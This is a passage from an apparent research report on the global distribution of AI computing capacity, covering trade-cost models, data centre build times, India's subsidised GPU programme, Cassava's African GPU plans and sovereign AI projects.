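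### What ten people can establish

The interviews show that people who know the industry find these mechanisms plausible, but not how much each one contributes. Lehdonvirta and colleagues call the explanations "potential". The three informants from cloud companies were closest to the decisions about where chips go, but their employers treat those decisions as confidential. Some of the other informants were openly guessing. Snowball sampling also tends to gather people who know one another and may share assumptions.

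The census cannot settle the matter either, because two of the explanations predict that the oldest chip will be in the most countries. One is that chips spread slowly. By October 2023 the V100 had had six years to spread, the A100 three and the H100 less than one. The other is a policy of putting weaker chips near users and stronger ones in a few hubs. Only later data can distinguish the two explanations.

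The scale explanation has some support from a cloud customer. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on an AI model of that name, describes its developers' search for a place to train it. Chips were generally available, but few locations had the large number of linked machines they needed at an acceptable cost. They worked with several cloud companies and moved between regions several times to follow the available capacity. This is only one team, but it had to make the choice that the informants described.

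### A trade model of compute

A World Bank economist has approached the question through costs. Lokshin (2026), in *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough*, asks whether a developing country with cheap electricity could sell computing to the rest of the world, much as an oil producer sells fuel. The model covers 85 countries and is Ricardian, meaning that trade arises because countries differ in what it costs them to produce something. It goes roughly like this:

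1. Estimate what an hour of GPU time costs to produce in each country. The inputs are hardware, electricity and the data centre itself, and a hot climate raises the cost because the machines need more cooling. Where a government subsidises power, use a price that covers the full cost of supply.
2. Limit how much each country can produce, according to its data centre capacity and its electricity grid.
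3. Add a delivery cost that grows with the delay between seller and buyer. Economists call this an "iceberg" cost, as if part of the cargo melted on the way. It applies to inference but not to training.
4. Add a "sovereignty premium" for each pair of countries, which is the extra cost that distrust of the seller's country imposes on the buyer.
5. Work out which countries would then export compute and to whom.

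Hardware makes up about 90% of the cost in the first step, and a GPU costs about the same everywhere. Power and buildings, where a poor country might have an advantage, make up the other 10%. Production costs therefore differ by only 12–20% between countries. Several developing countries are among the cheapest producers, but once Lokshin adds the premium for distrust, they lose nearly all their potential exports to OECD countries.

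High financing costs are a similar disadvantage. A company in a developing country that borrows locally may pay ten percentage points more for capital than a large American cloud company, which Lokshin estimates adds about $0.29 per GPU-hour. That is about four times the difference in electricity costs among the 20 cheapest producers, so that difference is about $0.07 per GPU-hour.

The financing figure is easy to reproduce. An owner has to recover the price of a machine over its life, with interest. Epoch AI converts the price into a yearly cost by multiplying it by a "capital recovery factor", which for an interest rate *r* and a life of *n* years is

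r(1 + r)ⁿ ÷ ((1 + r)ⁿ − 1).

Suppose a chip and its share of the server cost $35,000, last four years and run all the time. At 10% interest, the yearly cost is 0.315 times that price, or $11,040, which comes to $1.26 an hour. At 20%, the multiplier is 0.386 and the hourly cost is $1.54. The difference is $0.28 an hour, almost exactly Lokshin's figure.

The model can be used to compare a large cloud company that has cheap capital, in the country with the most expensive power of the top 20, with a company that borrows locally in the country with the cheapest power. The second company saves $0.07 an hour on electricity but pays $0.29 more for capital, so its costs are $0.22 an hour higher, before considering whether customers trust its government. Free electricity would make it cheaper than the first company only if its power bill had been above $0.22 an hour.

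Distrust alone can cancel a country's cost advantage. If compute costs 100 in the cheapest country and 120 in the most expensive, the cheapest loses its advantage over the most expensive once buyers are willing to pay 20% more to avoid it. Against a country in the middle of the range, a 10% premium is enough.

### How well the model fits

Investment has not followed cheap power. Kyrgyzstan is the cheapest producer in Lokshin's ranking, yet it has 5 megawatts of data centre capacity and almost no foreign investment to expand it. Malaysia, India and Brazil attract the most data centre investment among developing countries and are in the middle of the cost ranking.

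Malaysia also shows that a lack of financing can delay a project even in a popular location. According to the World Bank (2026), its private-sector arm, the IFC, provided early-stage money for a 300-megawatt campus in Johor because commercial lenders would not. Other investors followed, and a larger data centre company later bought the project. The Bank is describing its own success, but the sequence fits the model, since the site attracted investors once somebody had taken the first risk. Armenia is an exception in the other direction. It is not an obvious hub, but it is installing 50,000 GPUs as part of a $4 billion investment.

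Demand is also uneven. Rich countries bought 84% of the cloud computing that the United States exported in 2023, and low-income countries bought almost none, according to the World Bank's *Digital Progress and Trends Report 2025* (2025). A local data centre needs a large volume of local demand to be worthwhile, according to the same report.

The narrow spread in costs is the more reliable of the two main results, because it follows almost mechanically from the hardware's share of costs and its global price. The collapse of exports depends on the sovereignty premium, which is hard to measure because distrust has no observable market price. Some other inputs are also rough. Lokshin's *Reproducibility package for Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough* (2026) shows that the data centre capacities are estimates based on figures from market research firms and others, that about 20 countries' power prices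 came from a manual search, and that the grid reliability index includes scores Lokshin assigned by judgement.

The model also cannot test the informants' main idea, because it leaves out economies of scale. In a Ricardian model, an hour of compute costs a country the same however much it produces, up to its capacity. In another World Bank paper, on trade in cloud services, Charlita De Freitas, Kerf and colleagues make the same assumption explicitly, with constant returns to scale and identical technology everywhere. Neither model could show that big clusters attract more big clusters, even if they do.

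Economic models shouldn't assume that China pays the global price for hardware. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* estimates that a 400-megawatt data centre would cost about $2.4 billion to build in China and $4 billion in the United States. But the Chinese owner would have to use Huawei's CloudMatrix384, the best Chinese system when ChinaTalk made the comparison. It costs about $8 million, while Nvidia's Blackwell rack costs $2.6 million. The Huawei system is nearly twice as fast but uses four times the power. If all 400 megawatts went to these machines, the Chinese site would have about half the computing speed of the American one. Each unit of speed would cost at least 40% more in China, counting both the building and the machines. Export controls can therefore create a much larger cost gap than differences in power or construction.

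### Does the gap close as chips age?

Lehdonvirta and colleagues ended their 2024 paper with two possible futures. If slow spread was the cause, compute could gradually saturate the world, helped by chips from AMD, Intel and Huawei. If early advantage and scale were the cause, concentration could be as lasting as it is in many other industries. The evidence since then is mixed:

| | If slow spread is the cause | If scale and an early lead are the cause | What happened |
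|---|---|---|---|
| Countries with training-relevant chips | Keeps rising | Rises little | 17 in October 2023, 24 at the end of 2024 |
| American share of new AI compute | Falls | Holds or rises | 60–63% in 2022–2024, 78% in early 2026 |
| Largest sites | Appear in more countries | Stay where the first ones were | The top four are American, the fifth is Malaysian |

The growth in training hosts supports the view that AI chips spread slowly to more countries, though some of that growth may come from the second census's longer list of chips. Individual products are clearer evidence. H100s have reached Belgium, Germany and Australia since the first census, and AWS's Blackwell machine reached Mumbai eleven months after Virginia.

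AI chips are worth less by the time they reach countries that get each generation late. *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* (2025) estimates that training a useful model well below the frontier would cost Brazil or Mexico $8–14 million on H100s and $19–32 million on older A100s. A country limited to the older chips would pay more than twice as much for the same result.

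Leading models also become more expensive to train while a country tries to catch up. The cost of the final training run has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI figures in *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026). At that rate, a country two years behind would face a run about 12 times as expensive as the one it had been preparing for. Older models, however, become cheaper to reproduce. According to the paper, by 2026 a developer could reproduce for less than $10 million a 2023 model that had originally cost tens of millions to train, so a determined state can still build older models. *Sovereign by necessity?* also notes that growth may be slowing as power, money and data become the limits instead of chips, which would give latecomers a better chance.

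The rise in the American share of compute is the best evidence that slow spread is not the whole explanation. If delivery delays were the main problem, that share should have fallen as other countries caught up. Controls on sales to China must account for some of the rise. But if the United States took 78% of new compute in early 2026, at most 22% was left for all other countries, including China. Countries other than the United States and China had received about 18% since 2022, so their share cannot have grown much.

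The largest sites support the economies-of-scale explanation but only partly support the idea that compute gathers where there was an early lead. Malaysia had nothing better than a V100 in 2023 and now hosts one of the five most powerful AI sites in the world. That is inconsistent with strict path dependence, and with chips spreading slowly outwards from Nvidia's home market. Developers with a free choice of location will go wherever there is enough capacity, whether or not it is in America, as the Thomson team did when it changed regions.

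The slow spread of AI chips seems to explain who can rent a suitable one, while scale explains who hosts enough of them to train a leading model. It is harder to say how much the early American lead matters by itself, because the United States also has advantages today that are unrelated to having been first.

### Cheap power or quick power

Electricity may be one of those advantages. Training can run far from its users, so developers can look for power and land first, as GZERO Media (2026) reports in its piece on data centres in Trinidad and Tobago. In *Moving bits instead of watts*, Qu, Shi and colleagues (2026) propose building data centres where power is already available and sending the work there by fibre-optic cable. They note that a company can open a large data centre in one to two years, but a new high-voltage line takes four to eight, and new sites in Northern Virginia wait five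 to seven years for a connection.

Researchers estimated construction costs in more than 4,000 regions, then modelled power grids, gas pipelines, fibre, water and land across 149 countries. They project that 10–15% of the world's data centres will still be waiting for a grid connection in 2030 unless some of the work moves elsewhere. Moving it could bring more than 95% of the delayed capacity online. It would also cut construction costs by 44–47% and energy costs by 17–20%, compared with expanding local grids. Canada, the Nordic countries and the Arabian Peninsula rank highest as destinations.

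A 47% saving on construction is compatible with Lokshin's narrow range of costs because Lokshin's total also includes the chips. If power and buildings together make up a tenth of the cost of a GPU-hour, that saving lowers the total by less than 5%. A developer would be unlikely to build overseas for that, but might well do so to avoid waiting five years.

Qu and colleagues also exclude regions where investors face a high risk of not recovering their money. This is sensible for planning, but it removes many of the poor countries that interested Lokshin, so the results do not show that cheap power alone can attract investment.

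Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, put a price on the waiting. They modelled a 100-megawatt AI data centre over 12 years in ten countries, counting construction, machines, power, taxes, revenue and the time it takes to open. For a site in the United States worth about $10 billion over its life, they estimate these losses:

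| Change | Loss over the site's life |
|---|---|
| Opening one year late | $550 million |
| Electricity at twice the price | $441 million |
| No state tax incentives | $338 million |
| A 20% tariff on servers, partly passed on to buyers | $172 million |

Once fully running, such a site earns nearly $200 million a month, so a delay postpones a lot of revenue. In most years electricity costs less than 5% of revenue. This is close to Lokshin's point about the price of power, but it makes the supply of power much more important, because a site can still do well with expensive electricity but earns nothing without a power connection.

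The typical time from approval to running chips is about 22 months in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States, 34 in Britain, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. Phillips-Robins and colleagues compare a US and a European project from June 2025. That month, OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, received its first Nvidia chips, and the European Commission received 76 non-binding expressions of interest in building "AI gigafactories". By December the Texas site was running about 100,000 chips. Construction on the European project had still not started by June 2026.

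These estimates are rough medians that leave out early planning and land permits, so they understate the full wait. The model also covers a site that Phillips-Robins and colleagues describe as too small for frontier training. Speed probably matters even more to a developer of leading models, because a year's delay means a year of training on a smaller cluster than its rivals have.

The Emirates rank first among the ten countries, the United States second and Germany last, but the order could easily change. If American projects took a year longer, the United States would fall to fifth, behind the Emirates, Finland, Canada and India. If India could build a year faster, it would rise from fifth to second. This suggests that the American lead depends at least partly on present conditions, such as quick grid connections in Texas, and not only on having started early.

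### Large sites in allied countries

Phillips-Robins and colleagues use the model to argue that democracies should build together. They think the countries that host the largest sites will have the most influence over AI, and that no single democracy, including the United States, has enough power, land, money and equipment to build everything itself. They recommend faster permits, shorter grid queues and fast-track treatment for investment from allied countries. They advise against energy subsidies and tax cuts because public money would go to a profitable industry and would help less than faster grid connections.

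Many allies are far behind in AI compute. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together have less compute than Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana. They knew of no major AI cluster operating in Australia, Italy or South Korea, though Epoch AI's inventory now includes the Melbourne site.

The argument has a gap because the best place to build, by the model's measure, is the Emirates, which is not a democracy. A company that followed the model would go to the Gulf, and some already are. ORF Middle East attributes the growth there to money from state investment funds and to agreements with the United States that give access to advanced chips. Lokshin thinks that a lack of money and limited access to chips are two of the frictions holding back poorer countries, and the Gulf states have the wealth and diplomatic influence to remove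 both.

Neither money nor diplomacy has removed the risk of war. In the Carnegie model, a short conflict that delays Emirati projects by six months leaves them 1.7% less valuable than American ones. A long conflict, with a year's delay and higher insurance and building costs, puts the Emirates sixth of ten, 7.8% behind the United States. Finland and Canada look safer, and they do well in both the Carnegie and energy models because of their cheap power and cool climates. In the Carnegie model, they trail the United States because their data centres take longer to open.

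## Countries without training compute: accounts from users and public programmes

Few developers outside the United States and China want to train a leading model, but more want to train a modest one, adapt an existing one or run one for local users. Developers in several countries have described how a lack of nearby AI chips affects this work, and some governments and companies have tried to supply the chips.

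### Working while America sleeps

Qhala, a Kenyan start-up, is building a language model based on African languages, but has no computing power nearby and rents it from data centres outside Africa. Its employees cram their work into the morning, when most American programmers are asleep and data crosses the world faster (8 a.m. in Nairobi is 1 a.m. in New York and 10 p.m. the previous day in California). Adam Satariano and Paul Mozur described Qhala's situation in a June 2025 New York Times report, which the NZ Herald reprinted.

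The article gives no transfer speeds. A slow connection causes more delay the more often a team moves data. Uploading one terabyte takes about 22 hours at 100 megabits a second, which hardly matters to a developer who uploads the data once and then trains for three weeks, but matters much more to a team that sends new data and downloads results every day. Qhala's timetable suggests that it moves data daily.

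The computer scientist Nicolás Wolovick runs one of Argentina's most advanced AI computing centres, which uses ageing chips in a converted university room in Córdoba. His top students regularly leave for the United States or Europe, where they can use GPUs. Better pay and bigger laboratories presumably attract them too, so more chips might not keep them in Córdoba.

Satariano and Mozur interviewed more than two dozen executives and experts in 20 countries. They found that renting computing power from abroad can mean high prices, slow connections, foreign laws to comply with and exposure to decisions made by American and Chinese companies. Governments can also change the terms of access. Kenya's president attended a state dinner in Washington in 2024, and several months later the United States left Kenya off a list of countries with open access to advanced chips.

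These accounts show that the problems exist, but not how common or how expensive they are. Some of the speakers also run companies that would benefit from subsidised local compute.

### The case for renting

The experts Lehdonvirta and colleagues interviewed thought developers could usually send training jobs to American regions without losing much performance. One example comes from India's national programme, in which the company ZenteiQ trained two small models, Dhīr 2B and Dhīr 5B, from scratch on Google Cloud's TPUs, according to Financial Express' *Inside India's Rs 10,372 crore AI push to reduce Silicon Valley reliance*.

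Many companies do not need to train a model. In Singh's *India's AI compute race*, the technology chief of an Indian IT company says the company mainly uses GPUs for fine-tuning and inference, because building a large model takes too much compute and data for many start-ups.

Sahdev (2026), in *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half*, argues that governments should not subsidise compute because competition is already making it cheaper, and that India should instead spend the money on data in its many languages, which no foreign company will collect for it. The argument works for a country content to build what others built two years earlier, since the cost of reaching a given level of AI ability falls quickly. It works less well for a developer who needs particular chips now, because hourly chip prices do not always fall, as customers renewing H100 rentals found in 2026.

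Countries with local chips can still face unreliable power and high prices. Countries in sub-Saharan Africa had an average of 87 blackouts a year, compared with one in North America, according to the Tony Blair Institute's *State of Compute Access 2024* (2024). A data centre in sub-Saharan Africa therefore needs its own backup power, which adds to its costs. In the *SkyNomad* simulations, a job kept in Delhi cost more than three times as much as one that could move around Asia, so an Indian customer would have saved money by renting abroad.

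### India's subsidised GPUs

The large clouds already offered A100s in India in 2023, so India is better supplied than Kenya. But its IndiaAI Mission, a five-year programme worth a little over $1 billion, provides the most detailed figures on the results of a government's attempt to supply compute outside those clouds.

Private companies install the GPUs that start-ups and researchers use, and the Indian government pays part of the bill rather than buying the chips itself, as The Indian Express' *India's GPU capacity may triple to 100,000 by 2026-end* explains. Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) counts 14 such companies, including Jio Platforms, Tata Communications and Yotta. In the first round of bidding, ten companies agreed to supply 18,693 GPUs, 12,896 of them H100s. None of the providers named is in the Oxford or OECD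 samples, so those censuses leave out their chips.

Officials usually quote the number of GPUs "onboarded", meaning that companies have signed up to supply them through the programme. Far fewer were working for users:

| Stage | GPUs | As of |
|---|---|---|
| Target for the end of 2026 | 100,000 | February 2026 |
| Onboarded | more than 45,000 | June 2026 |
| Committed by providers | 33,099 | early 2026 |
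| Assigned to users | 12,638 | early 2026 |
| In use | 7,418 | early 2026 |

The bottom three figures come from an IndiaAI letter to providers that the Economic Times reported and veda.ng reproduces. The government has not published them itself. Telecom Live's *Underused GPUs raise questions about IndiaAI capacity build-out* (2026) attributes the low use to slow installation, slow allocation and customers' lack of money. In mid-2025, two of the first ten providers had yet to install any GPUs, according to Inc42's *Over 17K GPUs Installed Under IndiaAI Mission*.

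Applicants for an IndiaAI allocation must prove they are eligible, then submit a project proposal with an estimate of the hardware they need. The system automatically approves requests below 5,000 GPU-hours, enough to run an eight-GPU machine for 26 days. A committee reviews larger requests, according to the Takshashila Institution's *Democratising Compute in India* (2026), which puts the subsidy at up to 40%.

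ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026) reports that the Indian government had approved 9.3 million GPU-hours for 237 projects by August 2026, an average of about 39,000 hours each. A training run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 70 million GPU-hours on H100s, so the approved hours for all 237 projects add up to about 13% of what one such run needs.

The largest known award went to Sarvam AI, which has since released a model with 105 billion parameters (weights). According to press reports cited by veda.ng, the award was 4,096 H100s for six months, or about 18 million GPU-hours. This is almost twice the total for the 237 projects, so the official total probably leaves out the developers of national models. If Sarvam was using its whole allocation in early 2026, it accounted for more than half of the 7,418 GPUs in use.

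Experts disagree about whether to concentrate the chips in this way. In Singh's article, a partner at the consulting firm EY recommends giving them to a few deserving developers, because scale is so important for leading models. A research manager at the Indian Institute of Science would first guarantee a basic allocation, with little paperwork, to researchers working on languages and safety, because first-come-first-served rules favour institutions that are good at writing proposals.

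According to veda.ng, the advertised price of Rs 65 an hour applies to the cheapest chips on the list. It could instead be an average, because the average winning bid was about Rs 115, which a 40% subsidy reduces to Rs 69. The lowest bid for an H100 was about Rs 140, so a user would pay around Rs 84 an hour after the full subsidy, or 93 cents at 90 rupees to the dollar.

Such prices are good for users but hard on providers with idle chips. An owner who would need $1.26 an hour from a $35,000 chip in constant use would need about $5.70 per rented hour if customers used it only 22% of the time, which is several times the H100 bid. In October 2026 a senior official told Business Standard that there was "not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now" and that providers would be able to sell to customers anywhere in the world. The government plans to buy five years of use of the next 10,000 GPUs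 in advance and pass it on to applicants.

Two weeks later, Business Standard's *Artificial intelligence's next big bottleneck in India is a very small chip* (2026) reported that Indian AI companies were struggling to get chips, memory and power. Both reports can be right if companies need newer chips or larger clusters than the programme offers, or cannot afford their share of the cost. Some developers lacked access to suitable GPUs even though the country had thousands.

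### Cassava's 12,000 GPUs

Cassava Technologies, founded by the Zimbabwean billionaire Strive Masiyiwa, has the best-known plan for AI chips in Africa. It intends to install 12,000 Nvidia GPUs in South Africa, Nigeria, Kenya, Egypt and Morocco. Its Cape Town site had more than 2,000 in November 2026, according to Bannier's *Cassava maps path to 40,000 GPUs*. That is about a sixth of the planned total, and no GPUs are reported running at the other sites.

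The plan is also behind schedule. The first cluster was due to start in South Africa by June 2025, according to NTU's *Nvidia and Zimbabwean billionaire to boost African AI capacity* (2025). Cassava Technologies was still deploying it in March 2026, according to the company's *Cassava scales African AI Infrastructure with NVIDIA-Powered AI Factories*. A second South African site, in Johannesburg, has space for 20 megawatts of equipment but no construction or opening date.

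Cassava's larger numbers are aspirations. The Herald Ghana's *Cassava plans $720m AI infrastructure expansion across five African countries* describes the $720 million as money the programme would need over several years, not money already spent. That is $60,000 per GPU, including the supporting infrastructure. Cassava also hopes to have 40,000 GPUs by 2030, which would need more than 100 megawatts, but its executives say the final number will depend on customers and technology.

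So far the project has added compute in a country where the large clouds already offered training-relevant chips. It has not yet added any in Nigeria, Kenya, Egypt or Morocco, which are all in the "Compute Desert". A Kenyan company such as Qhala could send its work to Cape Town instead of another continent, but it would still be renting compute from abroad.

It might also have to wait for capacity. An executive in the group told Bannier that Cassava's AI sites had filled up sooner than expected. In 2025, Cassava said that at least 3,000 start-ups had expressed interest and that its five planned sites would meet only 10–20% of the region's demand. A full data centre is better evidence that customers will pay than expressions of interest, which cost nothing. Cassava's head in South Africa and Botswana still says affordability is what the company has to get right, particularly for students,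 researchers and small businesses.

The University of Cape Town is building a smaller shared facility for African researchers with a grant of about $4.2 million. The university hopes the facility will have about 100 users in its first year and 300 by its third, but has not disclosed how many accelerators it will buy.

### State-backed clusters by region

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey from Stanford University's AI institute, uses Epoch AI's data to count AI supercomputers that governments own or share with private companies. The totals for 2025 leave out planned machines:

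| Region | State-backed clusters |
|---|---|
| China | 85 |
| Europe and Central Asia | 44 |
| North America | 41 |
| East Asia and Pacific, without China | 27 |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 8 |
| Middle East and North Africa | 3 |
| South Asia | 2 |

The chart has no figure for sub-Saharan Africa. China has twice as many state-backed clusters as North America, though the United States had about five times China's recorded AI supercomputer performance in March 2025. The difference arises because private companies own most American compute and the chart counts small and huge clusters equally. South Asia's total of two is also a poor measure of India's programme, whose GPUs are in the data centres of many private companies.

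Europe's total rose from three in 2018. Stanford HAI attributes most of the growth to joint projects such as the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC), through which the European Union and participating countries buy supercomputers together. These machines can be built in places that the large cloud companies have passed over. Finland hosts the European supercomputer LUMI. Denmark, which had no cloud region from any of the six companies in the first Oxford census, launched an AI supercomputer called Gefion in 2024.

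Researchers usually apply for time on public machines and a committee decides, so these machines are not a full substitute for the cloud. They also vary greatly in size. Adastra2, a French partition open to academic and industrial researchers, has 112 AMD accelerators, about 1% of the number in LUMI.

### Who supplies the sovereign projects

*The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index from the Center for a New American Security, tracks 185 government-funded AI projects. Of these, 59% involve infrastructure such as data centres, supercomputers or programmes that give users access to compute. Governments announced more infrastructure projects in the first quarter of 2026 than in all of 2024.

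An announcement often comes long before a working machine, as four entries show:

| Project | Host | Accelerators | Status in mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abu Dhabi Sovereign AI Cloud | United Arab Emirates | More than 4,000 Nvidia Blackwell | Operating |
| Adastra2 | France | 112 AMD MI300A | Operating |
| 1HealthAI | Spain | Not specified | In development |
| African Compute Initiative | South Africa | Not disclosed | In development |

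The Abu Dhabi cluster's chips amount to roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, so the Emirates had substantial AI compute running before the much larger Stargate site opened. The Oxford and OECD counts don't include the cluster because Oracle runs it.

Investment is even more concentrated than the projects. The United Arab Emirates and Japan account for almost two-thirds of the investment that governments have disclosed, and the ten biggest spenders for about 90%. These totals combine early plans, approved budgets and money already spent, so they are a better guide to governments' ambitions than to their computing capacity.

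Most of the projects depend on foreign companies. More than three-fifths of the infrastructure and model projects disclose at least one foreign partner, and four-fifths of those, or about half of all the projects, involve an American company. Nvidia supplies the GPUs for 45% of the infrastructure projects.

The share of projects with no disclosed foreign partner rose from 31% to 37% between April and August 2026, but such projects can still depend on foreign chips. CNAS lists only Korean partners for A.X K1, a language model that SK Telecom built with South Korean government support, but the company trained it on between 1,024 and 1,536 Nvidia H200s.

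A.X K1 also shows what a country can do with compute well below the frontier. Its pre-training took about 73 days and at most 2.7 million GPU-hours, less than a third of what India has approved for its 237 projects. SK Telecom used those hours to train one model, while India has divided its hours among hundreds of users.
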